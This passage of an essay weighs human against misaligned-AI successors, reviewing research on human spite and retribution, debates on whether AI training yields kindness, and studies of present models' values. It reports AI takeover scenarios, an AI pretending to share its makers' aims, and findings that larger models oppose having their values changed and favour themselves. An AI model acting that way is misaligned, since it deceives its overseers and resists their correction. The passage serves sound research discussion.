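Some of this punishment had motives other than spite. Students who had lost tokens in one round were more likely to punish generous members in the next, probably because they guessed that those members had punished them. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that some students wanted to dominate the others, that some resented people whose generosity made them look bad, and that some hoped to push an equal contributor into contributing more, which is hardly antisocial.

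Antisocial punishment also varied between societies. It was harsher where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare-dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. According to National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders*, Herbert Gintis linked low levels of it to democracy in a commentary. China, however, has low levels without being democratic. The pattern is encouraging because it suggests that good institutions can keep spite under control, but it is less reassuring about a ruler who stands above every institution.

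Other experiments have removed the common project, so that players have no excuse to punish each other. Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald (2001) let people pay to destroy money that other players had won, and nearly two thirds did so. Many targeted players who had received an unearned advantage, which suggests envy or a sense of fairness. Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh (2009) gave two players money and let each destroy part of the other's. When the players had no retaliation to fear, they did so in almost 40% of decisions.

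These experiments have the same weakness as the dictator game, since volunteers may burn money out of boredom or to please the experimenter. Discounting the gifts in that game but not the burning would be inconsistent.

### Punishment for its own sake

Most people think wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and would not call this spite. They often defend punishment as a way to prevent crime. But when Kevin Carlsmith, John Darley and Paul Robinson (2002) asked people to sentence imaginary offenders, the sentences depended on how serious the crime was and whether the offender had an excuse, and depended little on how hard the crime was to detect, which matters a great deal for deterrence.

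In an experiment with real money, Molly Crockett and colleagues (2014) let people punish someone who would never find out about the punishment. Both victims and bystanders often paid to do this, even though it could not teach him anything. How much they punished in this way was unrelated to how retributive they said their motives were, so people may not know how much they want retribution.

Most people want retribution to fit the crime, and part of their anger comes from concern for the victim. A peaceful and wealthy society would also have few criminals to punish. But some people want no limit on punishment. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people in which 11–14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan agreed that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish evil people.

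It is hard to know how seriously to take such answers. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and ethics, noticed that a table from the same survey implied a quarter of Chinese respondents thought at least 58% of people deserved unbearable pain forever. He suspected that many had answered at random. The researchers replied that the table included inattentive participants, and that without them a quarter of Chinese respondents still thought at least 10% of people deserved this. Dai answered that even the filtered Chinese data might contain more careless answers than the American and British data.

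A person who answers a survey question about hell has not thought about what it would be like to build one. Some would surely change their minds if they had to watch one prisoner there for a year, and the error account may be right about them. Others hold a considered religious view that eternal punishment is just, and they would not regard their belief as an error.

### Moral beliefs as a way to gain status

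Dai also worries more generally about reflection. His 2021 essay *Morality is Scary* argues that AI researchers tend to imagine people as moral philosophers, who suspect they are confused about ethics and want to work out what they really value. He thinks this describes very few people. Drawing on Will Storr's book *The Status Game*, he suggests that most people take their moral views from the groups around them and gain standing by displaying those views.

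If he is right, moral beliefs can become extreme without anyone intending it. Suppose a group admires people who are strict with heretics. A member who wants to gain status must be a little stricter than the others, and stricter still once they copy him. Anyone who calls for moderation looks like a friend of heretics. After enough rounds of this, the group sincerely holds beliefs that none of its founders would have accepted.

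More time to think may not correct this, because members would use the time to find better arguments for the positions that win them admiration. In recent comments, Dai adds that the problem is hard even to discuss, because people lose status by admitting that they hold a moral view to gain status. He also thinks the vast majority of people lack both the ability and the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values. In *Morality is Scary*, he writes that part of him fears many futures with aligned AI more than a future in which a paperclip maximiser wipes out all biological life.

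One objection is that "status" can explain too much. It can explain both why a man gives to strangers (to look generous) and why he burns heretics (to look devout), so it does not predict which he will do. It also does not easily explain why people give when nobody can find out, as a third of players did in the double-blind dictator games. They may have wanted to think well of themselves, but wanting to be a person who helps strangers is quite close to wanting to help them.

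The same drive may also be responsible for much of what is good in people. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* uses "Approval Reward" to explain why humans do not always pursue power as ruthlessly as its author expects future AIs to. It describes Approval Reward as a part of the brain's reward system that plays a large role in how people treat each other and see themselves. On this account, people surrounded by others who admire kindness will often become sincerely kind. *Morality is Scary* is compatible with this account, and together they imply that human values depend heavily on what the surrounding group happens to admire.

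It matters whose admiration a human successor wants. A ruler who still cares what ordinary citizens think of him has a reason to treat them decently. If he surrounds himself with machines that admire whatever he does, his desire for approval no longer gives him that reason.

### Futures worse than an empty universe

Spite and retribution therefore matter more than selfishness in the comparison with AI. Like the ruler's prisons, they can make a human future worse than a galaxy of paperclips, which Carol scores at about 0.

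Suppose the survey about hell is roughly right, and that humanity divides all resources equally among people who never change their minds. Those who would build hell, about 12%, use their whole share to do so, and everyone else uses theirs for flourishing lives. If a unit of resources spent on hell is p times as bad as a unit spent on flourishing is good, the result for Carol is

0.88 − 0.12p,

which is negative when p is more than about 7.3. These assumptions are unfair to the 12%, most of whom would surely spend something on their own families. But hell by definition contains the worst suffering its builders can devise, so p could easily be much larger than 7.3.

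The majority might prevent this by trade, offering the minority half of a galaxy for private use in return for a promise to build no hells. An ordinary selfish person would accept, but a fanatic may not. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that fanatics often hold sacred values that rule out compromise, and considers the possibility that they permanently control part of the universe.

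Deliberate cruelty is especially dangerous because the worst suffering, like a good future, is unlikely to come about by accident. A torturer who controls a galaxy will search for ways to make suffering more intense and longer lasting, while an agent that causes suffering as a side effect has no reason to cause more than its work requires.

Affection can also cause harm. The essayist Brian Tomasik worries that people who love nature might spread wild animals to other planets. Many wild animals die soon after birth, often painfully, so spreading them could create far more misery than joy. Tomasik has also argued that an AI with slightly wrong human values might cause more suffering than one with completely alien values. The first AI might, for example, learn that there should be many conscious beings without learning that they should be happy.

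### Suffering that an indifferent AI might cause

An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips could still cause suffering. In a 2017 paper on *suffering risks* (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale), Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor note that pain seems to have evolved because it is useful for guiding behaviour. This suggests that pain might be the simplest way to guide behaviour. An AI that needed billions of robots or software workers might therefore build them to feel pain if that made them work better.

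Humans evolved to feel empathy among others whose cooperation they needed, but a single misaligned AI without rivals might not need anyone's cooperation, and so might have no empathy to restrain it. If it were indifferent to suffering, it would accept any amount that came with an efficient design. It might also run detailed simulations of living creatures for research, and those creatures might suffer too.

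Sotala and Gloor acknowledge that the scale of this problem depends on what suffering requires. If quite simple programs can suffer, an indifferent AI could create vast amounts of suffering without any special reason to. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, far fewer of the programs it uses would suffer. Pain also may not remain the most efficient design. Evolution could only modify animals that already existed, but an engineer can give a machine a damage signal and a rule for responding to it. Nobody knows whether a sophisticated version of this would amount to pain.

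Human successors might also build workers that suffer, as Barnett fears, and Sotala and Gloor list indifference to non-human minds as another route to the same outcome. But people with a little concern for their machines would have a reason to choose a painless design even if it cost slightly more, whereas an indifferent AI would choose whichever design was cheaper. The risk of suffering as a by-product is therefore a reason to prefer human successors, though perhaps a modest one. But humans might also cause suffering deliberately, which is a reason to fear them.

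A final calculation with invented numbers shows how these two considerations might balance. Suppose that an indifferent AI spends 1% of its resources on workers whose suffering is twice as bad as flourishing is good, so its future scores −0.02 for Carol. Suppose also that human successors have a 95% chance of a mediocre future worth 0.3 and a 5% chance of a cruel one worth −5. On average, the human future is worth

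0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × (−5) = 0.035,

and Carol prefers the humans. If the chance of the cruel future is 6% instead of 5%, the average falls to −0.018, almost exactly what the AI scores. If it is 7%, she prefers the AI.

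## Where human empathy comes from and whether AI training would produce it

The AI in that comparison cares about nobody. If it devoted a tenth of its resources to flourishing lives, its score would rise from −0.02 to 0.08, and Carol would prefer it to the humans even if their chance of a cruel future was only 5%. The result therefore depends heavily on the fourth premise, that a misaligned AI's goals are unlikely to include concern for the welfare of others. One way to assess this premise is to ask how humans came to have this concern and whether AI training contains anything similar.

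### How helping can spread

A gene becomes more common if its carriers leave more offspring, so a gene that makes people help others but leave fewer offspring themselves ought to die out. Biologists have found several reasons why it may not. Suppose that helping reduces the helper's number of surviving offspring by c and increases the recipient's by b.

Among relatives, the explanation is *kin selection*. If a gene leads a woman to help her sister, the sister has an even chance of carrying the same gene, so the gene partly helps itself. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed that such helping can spread when

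r × b > c,

where r is how closely the two are related (1/2 for full siblings, 1/8 for first cousins). A sacrifice that costs one child therefore pays if it gives a sister more than two extra children, or a cousin more than eight.

Unrelated people can gain from helping each other if they meet repeatedly. A hunter who shares his meat today may get some of another hunter's tomorrow. If people help only those who helped them last time, cheats can't displace helpers when w × b > c, where w is the chance that two people will meet again, b is the benefit to the person helped, and c is what the helper gives up. Reputation can also sustain helping between people who may never meet again. If people hear how others have behaved and help only those with a good reputation, the condition becomes q × b > c, where q is the chance that the other person knows the helper's reputation.

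A creature that felt nothing could satisfy all of these conditions. It would keep track of its relatives and the favours it owed, help others only as much as was worthwhile, and ignore a dying stranger in a foreign country. The conditions help to explain why human concern weakens towards outsiders, but not why people have feelings for others instead of just remembering favours.

### From helping to caring

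Human empathy may have evolved partly because early humans were bad at tracking how closely they were related and at deceiving each other. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest this in *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone who can't tell a second cousin from a stranger may do best by feeling a general warmth towards whoever lives nearby. And if people can usually tell when someone is only pretending to care, the easiest way to win their trust is to care.

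*Human Values Are Contingent*, from the same supplement, offers a guess about how empathy arose. Early humans needed to predict who was a friend and who was about to betray them. Other people's brains are very complicated, but each person had a similar brain to use as a template. They could imagine having someone else's beliefs and wishes, and see what they themselves would then think or do. This imagining was never completely separate from their own feelings, so people wince when they see someone else drop a rock on a toe.

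Yudkowsky and Soares expect the true history to be more complicated, but if this account is roughly right, empathy began as a side effect of a shortcut that works only between similar minds. They imagine aliens who were good at mathematics before they lived in large groups, and who could sense that one individual shared half their ancestry and another an eighth. Such aliens might form alliances without ever developing a general warmth that could extend to anyone.

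Accidents of culture also shaped human empathy. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the Christian belief in a God who made everybody did much to end slavery, and they doubt that every path human history could have taken would have led people to care about everyone equally.

### Other ways to do the same work

Some researchers hope that AI training will tend to produce kindness, because kindness is so useful to a mind that develops among other minds. In his 2022 essay "Niceness is unnatural," Soares gives four reasons to doubt this.

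Kindness is only one way for agents to solve the problem of trust. They could also build up a record of honesty, let others inspect their reasoning, or merge with their allies. Yudkowsky and Soares compare kindness to the blood in a human arm. A robot's arm works without blood, though someone who had seen only living arms might think every arm needs it.

Soares also thinks that many features of human kindness could have been different, such as how far people adopt each other's aims, how long their patience lasts and which kinds of cheating make them angry. A mind that differed in these ways might be cooperative without being what humans would call nice. Power might also corrupt an alien mind differently from how it corrupts people, in ways that nobody thought to guard against.

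His third reason is that an AI does not start with a human brain that it can use to model humans, and it has no human body. It has to learn about human pain as a fact about something unlike itself. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another part of the supplement, adds that AI systems learn by imitating text and solving artificial problems, while our ancestors had to find mates and allies in small bands.

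Finally, Soares doubts that an AI's kindness would survive reflection. Suppose training makes an AI kind only when a smiling human is in front of its camera. If the AI noticed that it ignores humans it can't see, it could become consistent by caring about all humans or about none. Humans face the same choice, but an AI might make it by different principles.

Christiano finds this kind of argument unpersuasive. In the comments on Soares's 2023 essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he discusses a list of about ten accidents that Yudkowsky thinks made humans kind. Christiano sees no reason to think that humans were unusually lucky in all ten. If each accident adds a little kindness, a longer list makes it more likely that other minds would have some too.

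Soares and Christiano disagree about whether each relevant feature of a mind adds some kindness or kindness requires all of them. Suppose there are ten such features and any mind has an even chance of having each one. If each feature contributes a tenth of human kindness, the average mind is half as kind as a human, and only one in 1,024 has no kindness at all. If kindness requires all ten, only one mind in 1,024 has any. Soares's examples of settings that have to be right suggest the second case, while Christiano thinks the items on the list look more like the first. Neither has a good way to check, since humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has studied.

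Christiano does find one argument for a difference between humans and AIs persuasive. Natural selection shaped human feelings when our ancestors were not yet smart enough to reason their way around them, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. If kindness often lowered the AI's scores, continued training might eventually remove it. This would not happen if kindness didn't lower the scores, or if developers rewarded it.

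### Whether empathy arises by default

The neuroscientist and AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks empathy depends much less on luck. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), he argues that it follows from the way mammals learn what is good for them.

The brain receives only a few simple rewards and penalties, such as the taste of sugar or the pain of a burn, but it has to judge many kinds of situations, most of them new. It therefore learns a *reward model*, which predicts how good or bad a situation will be from the brain's internal picture of it. The brain pictures "I am burning my hand" and "she is burning her hand" in similar ways because both involve the general concepts of burning and hands. A reward model that has learned to treat the first as bad will tend to treat the second as bad too, even if every reward the brain received was selfish.

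A brain could avoid this only by learning separate concepts for itself and for others, which Millidge thinks would need at least twice the storage and twice the experience. His theory also predicts that empathy should be stronger between similar creatures and common among mammals, and there is some evidence for both. People feel more empathy for species that are more closely related to humans. Rats have refused to pull a lever for food when doing so gave another rat a painful shock.

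On this view, evolution often had to limit empathy. Millidge mentions a study of Jewish Israeli and Arab Palestinian adolescents whose brain recordings showed an early response to the pain of people on both sides. Their response to the other side's pain then faded, while their response to their own side's pain grew.

If an AI learned its rewards in a similar way, and represented human experiences much as it represented its own, it might come to care about humans without anyone intending it. Millidge thinks that training on human text makes this more likely, but that lacking a human body makes it less likely. His mechanism also requires the AI to have something like the relevant experience itself, because it works by extending a feeling from oneself to others, and an AI that has never felt pain would have no dislike of its own pain to extend.

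Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces social feelings and what this implies for AI, thinks the theory fails even for humans. In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), he points out that adults who have tasted both tofu and feta have learned the difference, so their feelings about one have no direct effect on their feelings about the other. By Millidge's reasoning, people who like one should tend to like the other, because both are pale foods eaten with a fork and the brain should represent them similarly.

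Byrnes then compares eating tofu with watching his friend Ahmed eat it. Byrnes tastes the tofu and feels full only when he eats it himself. If his brain at first predicted a reward from watching Ahmed eat, the reward would not come, and the brain would correct the prediction. If each correction reduced the mistaken prediction by 10%, about half a percent of it would be left after 50 corrections. Byrnes accepts that a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, but he doesn't think the pleasure would last.

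Some spillover seems to last, since many adults tense their stomachs when they see somebody punched there. Byrnes answers that a needless cringe does almost no harm. If a sudden movement has a 2% chance of coming before a blow, it is worth tensing every time, so there is little pressure on the brain to unlearn the habit. But empathy leads people to endure torture and upend their lives for others, and a learning system should correct mistakes that are so harmful to the learner.

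Millidge's theory can still hold if something in the brain prevents the correction, and according to Byrnes, Millidge gave him roughly this reply. But the theory then offers much less reason to hope that AI will develop empathy. If human empathy lasts only because extra machinery evolved to protect it, an AI will not have that machinery unless developers add it or training happens to produce something similar.

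Developers can at least build AI agents that model others on themselves. Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues (2024) designed a method called EMOTE that lets an AI agent work out what another agent wants by comparison with its own values. For example, it can treat another agent's attraction to red balls as similar to its own attraction to green ones. This helps the first agent understand the other, but does not by itself make it want the other to get the red balls.

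Commenting on Byrnes's essay, Matthew Barnett argues that people who live where hurting others is against their own interests come to believe that it is wrong, and keep this belief when circumstances change. An AI that did well in training by being considerate might also develop lasting concern for others this way. Byrnes objects that people don't turn every useful habit into a moral rule. It is usually sensible to wear comfortable shoes or use a bookmark, but nobody feels guilty about stopping when there is a reason to. He thinks humans turn certain habits into morals because they have an innate drive to adopt the standards of people they admire.

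### The genetic bottleneck

Another argument is that the genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain. Human DNA has about three billion letters, each one of four kinds, so it can hold about six billion bits of information. An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Even at one bit per connection, a full wiring plan would need more than 16,000 times the genome's capacity.

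Genes therefore cannot directly specify an adult's values. *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* argues that because each person learns the concept of death from experience, the genome cannot contain a circuit that detects when that person is thinking about death. The same should apply to the concept of "a stranger who needs help". Natural selection had to use cruder mechanisms. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, also from the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes a similar point about food. Genes for a concept of health would have been very hard for natural selection to find, so humans evolved a taste for certain foods instead.

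If kindness arose in the same way, it may extend so widely because it is crude. A gene that makes adults respond tenderly to large eyes and helpless cries will mostly benefit their own children, but it will also benefit other people's children and sometimes animals such as seals, which evolution could not easily exclude.

AI training has no such bottleneck. It directly adjusts the many billions of connections in a large system and can produce very specific dispositions. An AI might become considerate only towards the user it is talking to, and only in conversations that resemble the ones developers reward. It could then behave like a kind person in every case anyone checked without having any general concern for others.

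Christiano doubts that the bottleneck explains human kindness. People care a little about weak strangers even though they can easily tell strangers from relatives and the weak from the powerful, so the bottleneck did not force them to treat everyone alike.

The precision of AI training could also be an advantage. Natural selection could not make our ancestors want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of genes. An AI that has read millions of books probably has a concept of kindness, which training might turn into a motive. But having the concept may not be enough, since our ancestors knew what grandchildren were and few people today try to have as many as possible.

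Whether precision helps depends partly on what developers select for. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares AI training to dog breeding, in which people have selected for good behaviour. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks fears that competition between AI systems will work like natural selection in the wild and favour selfish ones. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that markets weed out unsuccessful AIs, but deny that this is enough to make the survivors selfish. A company that sells assistants has good reason to discard one that is rude to customers. But the company can select only on behaviour it observes, just as a breeder sees only how a dog behaves around people.

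### What models learn from human text

The best case against the fourth premise comes from how developers build language models. In *pretraining*, they teach a model to predict human text. In *post-training*, they reward it for the behaviour they want, which usually includes being helpful, honest and considerate. Neither stage resembles picking a goal at random from all possible goals.

In a December 2025 talk on how human-like the motives of safe AI need to be, Joe Carlsmith said that human ideas of good and bad are available to shape an AI's preferences. Pretraining also teaches a model about human characters, and post-training may work by calling up one of them, a helpful assistant. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but was speaking for himself, gave the example of a model that researchers trained to write faulty code. It began to behave badly in other ways too, as if it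 had concluded it was the sort of person who would write such code.

If training an AI into one bad habit can make its whole character worse, rewarding it for kindness may give it a good character. Developers who failed to instill exactly the values they wanted might still end up with an AI that cared about people, because most of the characters in the human text it learned from did. But that text also includes torturers and con artists, so learning from it doesn't guarantee a kind character.

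An AI could also understand kindness without being motivated to be kind. Millidge expects that any system that learns enough about the world will come to model what others think and feel, since this makes them easier to predict, but it could use this knowledge to deceive them, as a con artist does.

A novelist can write a saint's thoughts and a murderer's equally convincingly, and her readers cannot tell from either how she herself would act. A model trained to play a considerate assistant might likewise have aims of its own, separate from the character's. Or it might have no aims apart from the character's, in which case the assistant's kindness is as real as any motive the system has. The considerate behaviour of many present models is consistent with both possibilities.

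### Near misses and unrelated goals

How much a misaligned AI would care about others depends on how its training failed. It might have learned a distorted version of what its makers wanted. For example, an AI meant to improve people's lives might learn to care about how satisfied they feel at the end of a conversation. Its values would be wrong, but people would still matter to it.

The AI might instead have acquired an unrelated goal and only pretended to share its makers' aims, the possibility Grace acknowledges. Much of the disagreement about the fourth premise is over which of these failures is more likely. Many who expect near misses think an AI would keep some concern for people, while many who expect unrelated goals think it would keep none.

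An AI with almost the right motives could still turn out badly. *A lot of people want kids*, again from the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares an AI's friendliness to human sexual desire. That desire used to lead reliably to children, but people wanted sex more than they wanted to spread their genes, so they invented contraception. An AI that wanted something close to friendliness might likewise invent a substitute that it liked better and that helped nobody. However, human parents don't usually replace their children with dolls, so some motives keep their original object even when technology offers alternatives.

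### A small regard for weaker beings

Training that comes close to producing human empathy might still leave an AI with only slight concern for people. In his exchange with Soares, Christiano argued that even slight concern could be enough to keep humans alive. He thinks people would together devote well over a millionth of their resources to respecting the preferences of weaker beings. AI systems learn from people and have strong incentives to be kind in training, so he finds it odd to be confident that they would have a million times less of this concern than humans have. He puts the chance that AI takeover kills billions of people at about 50%, but he rejects the claim that a misaligned AI would almost certainly use everyone for raw materials.

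Very small fractions matter because the resources are so large. The Earth receives slightly less than half a billionth of the sun's light. An AI that took over the solar system and cared enough about humans to give up a billionth of that light could leave them all the sunlight they have now. A trillionth could not keep the Earth warm, but it could supply about twenty times as much energy as humanity currently uses.

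One objection is that an AI's other desires may outweigh a slight regard for people. Humans spend something on animal welfare but far more on eating animals, and a typical chicken would be better off if humans had never heard of chickens. So an AI would need both to care slightly about people and to want nothing else that conflicts badly with their interests. A commenter on Soares's essay asked why an AI that picked up a trace of human kindness would not also pick up some human spite, and said he might prefer to be killed. Christiano agreed that an AI might well have wishes about humans that conflict with their own, and claimed only that it would probably not be wholly indifferent to them.

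Soares objected that an AI might help humans in ways nobody would want. His later piece with Yudkowsky, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, describes an AI that wants free people to get what they want. It might grant every wish, including the first one someone makes for everyone to die. It might hold humanity forever to the moral views of the 2020s, or decide that worms count as people and build a paradise for them. It might also edit humans until it liked them better, much as people who love nature might still eliminate the mosquitoes that kill children.

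Christiano thinks this makes helping sound harder than it is. He argues that if ordinary people were trying to help weaker creatures and the creatures hated the plan, the people would try something else, and they could leave the creatures alone if they feared making things worse. Soares replied that the creatures might agree to each small change and still end up in a situation they would have rejected at the outset. But he also said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI might keep humans around and warp them instead of killing them.

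Oliver Habryka, another participant, doubted that even humans would keep this regard after long reflection. He expected he might stop giving special weight to beings that happen to exist and care instead about better ones that could. Christiano answered that this was a claim about people rather than AI, and that most people would find it hard to believe. Someone else pointed out that an agent with some kindness would try to protect that kindness while changing itself, though this would help only if the AI's idea of kindness was one that humans would recognise.

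This argument matters a great deal to anyone who wants to survive an AI takeover, but much less to the choice between successors. As with the sect that wanted paperclips, a billionth of all resources may be nearly everything Anna wants for herself and her family, but if value grows in proportion to resources, it adds almost nothing by Carol's standards. A trace of regard would therefore do little to change Carol's preference for human successors. Changing it would take a motive strong enough to direct a substantial share of resources.

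### How human-like an AI's motives need to be

Carlsmith's talk was mainly a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He summarised the book as arguing that current methods will give AIs a tangle of strange drives, and that the world such an AI most wants will be worthless to humans. Since a superintelligent AI will be able to get what it most wants, the book concludes that the human future will be lost. Carlsmith finds the first claim plausible, though uncertain, but he does not think that disaster follows from it.

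He compares AI motives to image classifiers, the programs that label photographs. A classifier can label a carefully altered picture of a gorilla as a school bus, a mistake no human would make. It is alien in this sense, yet it labels most new pictures correctly. An AI with strange motives will likewise behave strangely in some situations, but its strange motives alone don't show that it will do so in the situations that matter, or that it will seize power.

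He thinks the standard of perfect values applies to an AI that will rule the universe without limits, and that developers should build AIs that follow instructions safely instead of building one like that. Such an AI might refuse to take part in something immoral, but would not resist being shut down. If this worked, humans would stay in control and would not have to choose an AI successor. This approach is less reassuring about an AI that has already taken over, because its goals then matter more than whether it used to follow instructions.

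Carlsmith also distinguishes an AI that is fit to rule the universe from one that we would trust to rule it more than we would trust any human. He thinks the second may be much easier to build, and that it is plausibly not that hard to make an AI that behaves more ethically than many average people in everyday matters. Everyday conduct is weak evidence of how anyone would use power over a galaxy, but people who would rather give that power to a kind neighbour than a cruel one already rely on such evidence.

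If training does give AIs human-like characters, they may have human faults too. Carlsmith notes that an AI's situation would be terrible for a human, and that some of the safety measures developers might want would be wrong to impose on a person. An AI that had learned to react as people do might resent such treatment.

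## What tests and incidents show about the values of present AI systems

Researchers have studied which values AI models express in conversation, what they choose when forced to, and how they behave after their training goes wrong. These studies don't show what a model would do if it controlled the resources of a galaxy, but some results help to distinguish a model that wants people to fare well from one that only behaves as if it did.

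### Values in ordinary conversation

In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic studied the values that the company's AI model, Claude, expresses in conversations with the public. They began with a random sample of 700,000 conversations from a week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude had to make a judgement and not just state facts. They then used Claude itself to label the values in its replies.

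*Values in the Wild* found 3,307 different values in Claude's conversations with users. The most common were helpfulness, in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). These are the values of a good employee, and they do not show that Claude has any concern for others that would last after the job ended.

Claude's refusals are more informative. It strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0% of conversations, mostly when the user asked for harmful or unethical material, and it tended to cite ethics and harm prevention. A model that only tried to please the user would have complied. But Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such requests, so the refusals show that the training worked, but they don't show whether Claude cares about the potential victims.

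When Claude supported a user who had expressed a value, it also expressed that value about a fifth of the time. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this repetition is tact or flattery. They also acknowledge that Claude, which labelled the values, may be inclined to find helpfulness in its own replies, although human reviewers agreed with 98.8% of a sample of its labels.

### Questionnaires and moral dilemmas

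Questionnaires designed for people make it easier to compare models with humans. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) draws on the World Values Survey, Schwartz's theory of values, and about 150,000 queries to language models. It reports that advanced models have a stable core of values, but that their answers vary when someone repeats the question. It therefore treats a model's value as a spread of likely answers instead of a fixed position.

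In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the possible answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. This is a reason to doubt that the models have opinions on these questions.

*Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash everyday dilemmas from Reddit. All three consistently put exploration and growth above benevolence and connection, whereas the people in Schwartz and Bardi's surveys put benevolence first. This need not mean that the models are less caring, because they were considering somebody else's dilemma, and a friend who advises you to take a job abroad may care about you a great deal.

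Cheung and colleagues (2025) compared language models with people on moral dilemmas. The models had a stronger *omission bias*, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. The models were also more altruistic than people in dilemmas about whether to give something up for the common good.

An AI with a strong omission bias might be reluctant to seize power by force, which is reassuring, but if it ended up in power anyway, it might do nothing to relieve a famine. Cheung and colleagues also found that the models leaned towards answering "no" however the question was worded. This tendency is hardly a value, because a model that answers "no" both when asked whether a doctor should give a drug and when asked whether she should withhold it favours neither choice.

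Emotional details can have a similarly large effect. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that models in the GPT-4 and Claude series completely reversed their judgement of a scenario about a ban after the researchers added a mention of "sleepless nights and anxiety". If this is sympathy, it depends on wording, and a different phrase may be able to remove it.

### Dictator games

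*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports an experiment in which models played the dictator game with between $5 and $15 to divide. Models that reason before answering gave more when the researchers had induced sadness, as people do. The effect was weaker and less consistent in models that answer straight away.

A model loses nothing by giving money away, whereas a student who gives away $3 has less to spend on lunch. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) explains that researchers read gifts in this game as signs of generosity, fairness or concern. But a model's gift may only reflect its prediction of how the character it is playing would behave. Researchers can also choose the character. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses prompts for dividing $100 that differ only in whether they call the model a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker.

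A model's stated preferences also don't reliably predict how it plays games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates models' preferences from their answers to questions, then uses those estimates to predict their play in the last round of various games, when there are no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff. This error is worrying because much of what Anna wants to know about a successor is how much it would keep for itself.

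### Choosing between lives

In February 2025, researchers led by the Center for AI Safety claimed in *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) that language models already have value systems of their own. They had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property.

A model may choose differently when someone repeats a question, so they gave each outcome x an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and fitted these numbers to the model's choices. The probability of choosing x over y is then

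Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns a gap in value into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model chooses the better outcome about 84% of the time.

Larger models' choices fitted this formula better. The largest had circular preferences, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, in fewer than 1% of the cases where a circle was possible. Larger models also tended to dislike outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, though some remained attracted to them. Less reassuringly, larger models were more opposed to having their own values changed.

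In the most widely discussed result, GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Other researchers have found similar self-regard. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models needed only a slight cue about their identity to associate themselves with positive attributes in word tests.

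The figure of ten to one partly reflects how the researchers calculated it. They assumed that the value of saving N people from a given country is a × ln(N) + b, so that each doubling of the number adds the same amount. Suppose that a is the same for two countries and b differs by g. Then one life from the favoured country is worth

e^(g/a)

lives from the other. If g is 2.3 times a, this comes to about ten. If g is half as large, it comes to about three. A moderate difference in ratings can therefore look like a monstrous difference in the value of lives.

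Khan and colleagues challenged the result more directly. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same 11 countries, but gave it five possible answers, including "No preference". It chose "No preference" for every pair. When they removed that option, the unequal ranking came back.

The original question also asks which state of the world the model would prefer. A model could read this as asking which of two pieces of news is better, without assuming that the people in the other option will die. When both options state who dies and who lives, the weights GPT-4o gives to different people's lives are much closer together.

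GPT-4o might have chosen "No preference" only because its training taught it that this is the acceptable answer, while still having a preference. Its ranking when it has to choose is not random, so it has some leaning. But that leaning disappears when the model can decline to choose, which makes it a poor basis for predicting that the model would sacrifice ten Americans.

Later work repeats the method on newer models without settling this dispute. In *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, Arctotherium found only one model, Grok 4 Fast, that valued people roughly equally across race and sex. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* uses the choices of models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 to rank people, companies and countries. Its scores exclude refusals, so a model that usually declined to rank countries could still appear to have strong preferences among them.

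### Whether models act on their preferences

A model's ranking of outcomes matters to Anna only if the model would act on it. Zhou and Ackerman tested this on seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They first inferred each model's preferences among outcomes such as saving the lives of people of various religions or nationalities. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices set aside for checking.

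They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. The instructions said that each piece was for a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Other AI models judged the entries without knowing what was at stake. A model that cared about the outcomes it ranked highly might write better when one of them was the prize.

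| What differed between the two entries | How often the first one won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, against a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| Told to make a strong effort, against not told | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class", against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

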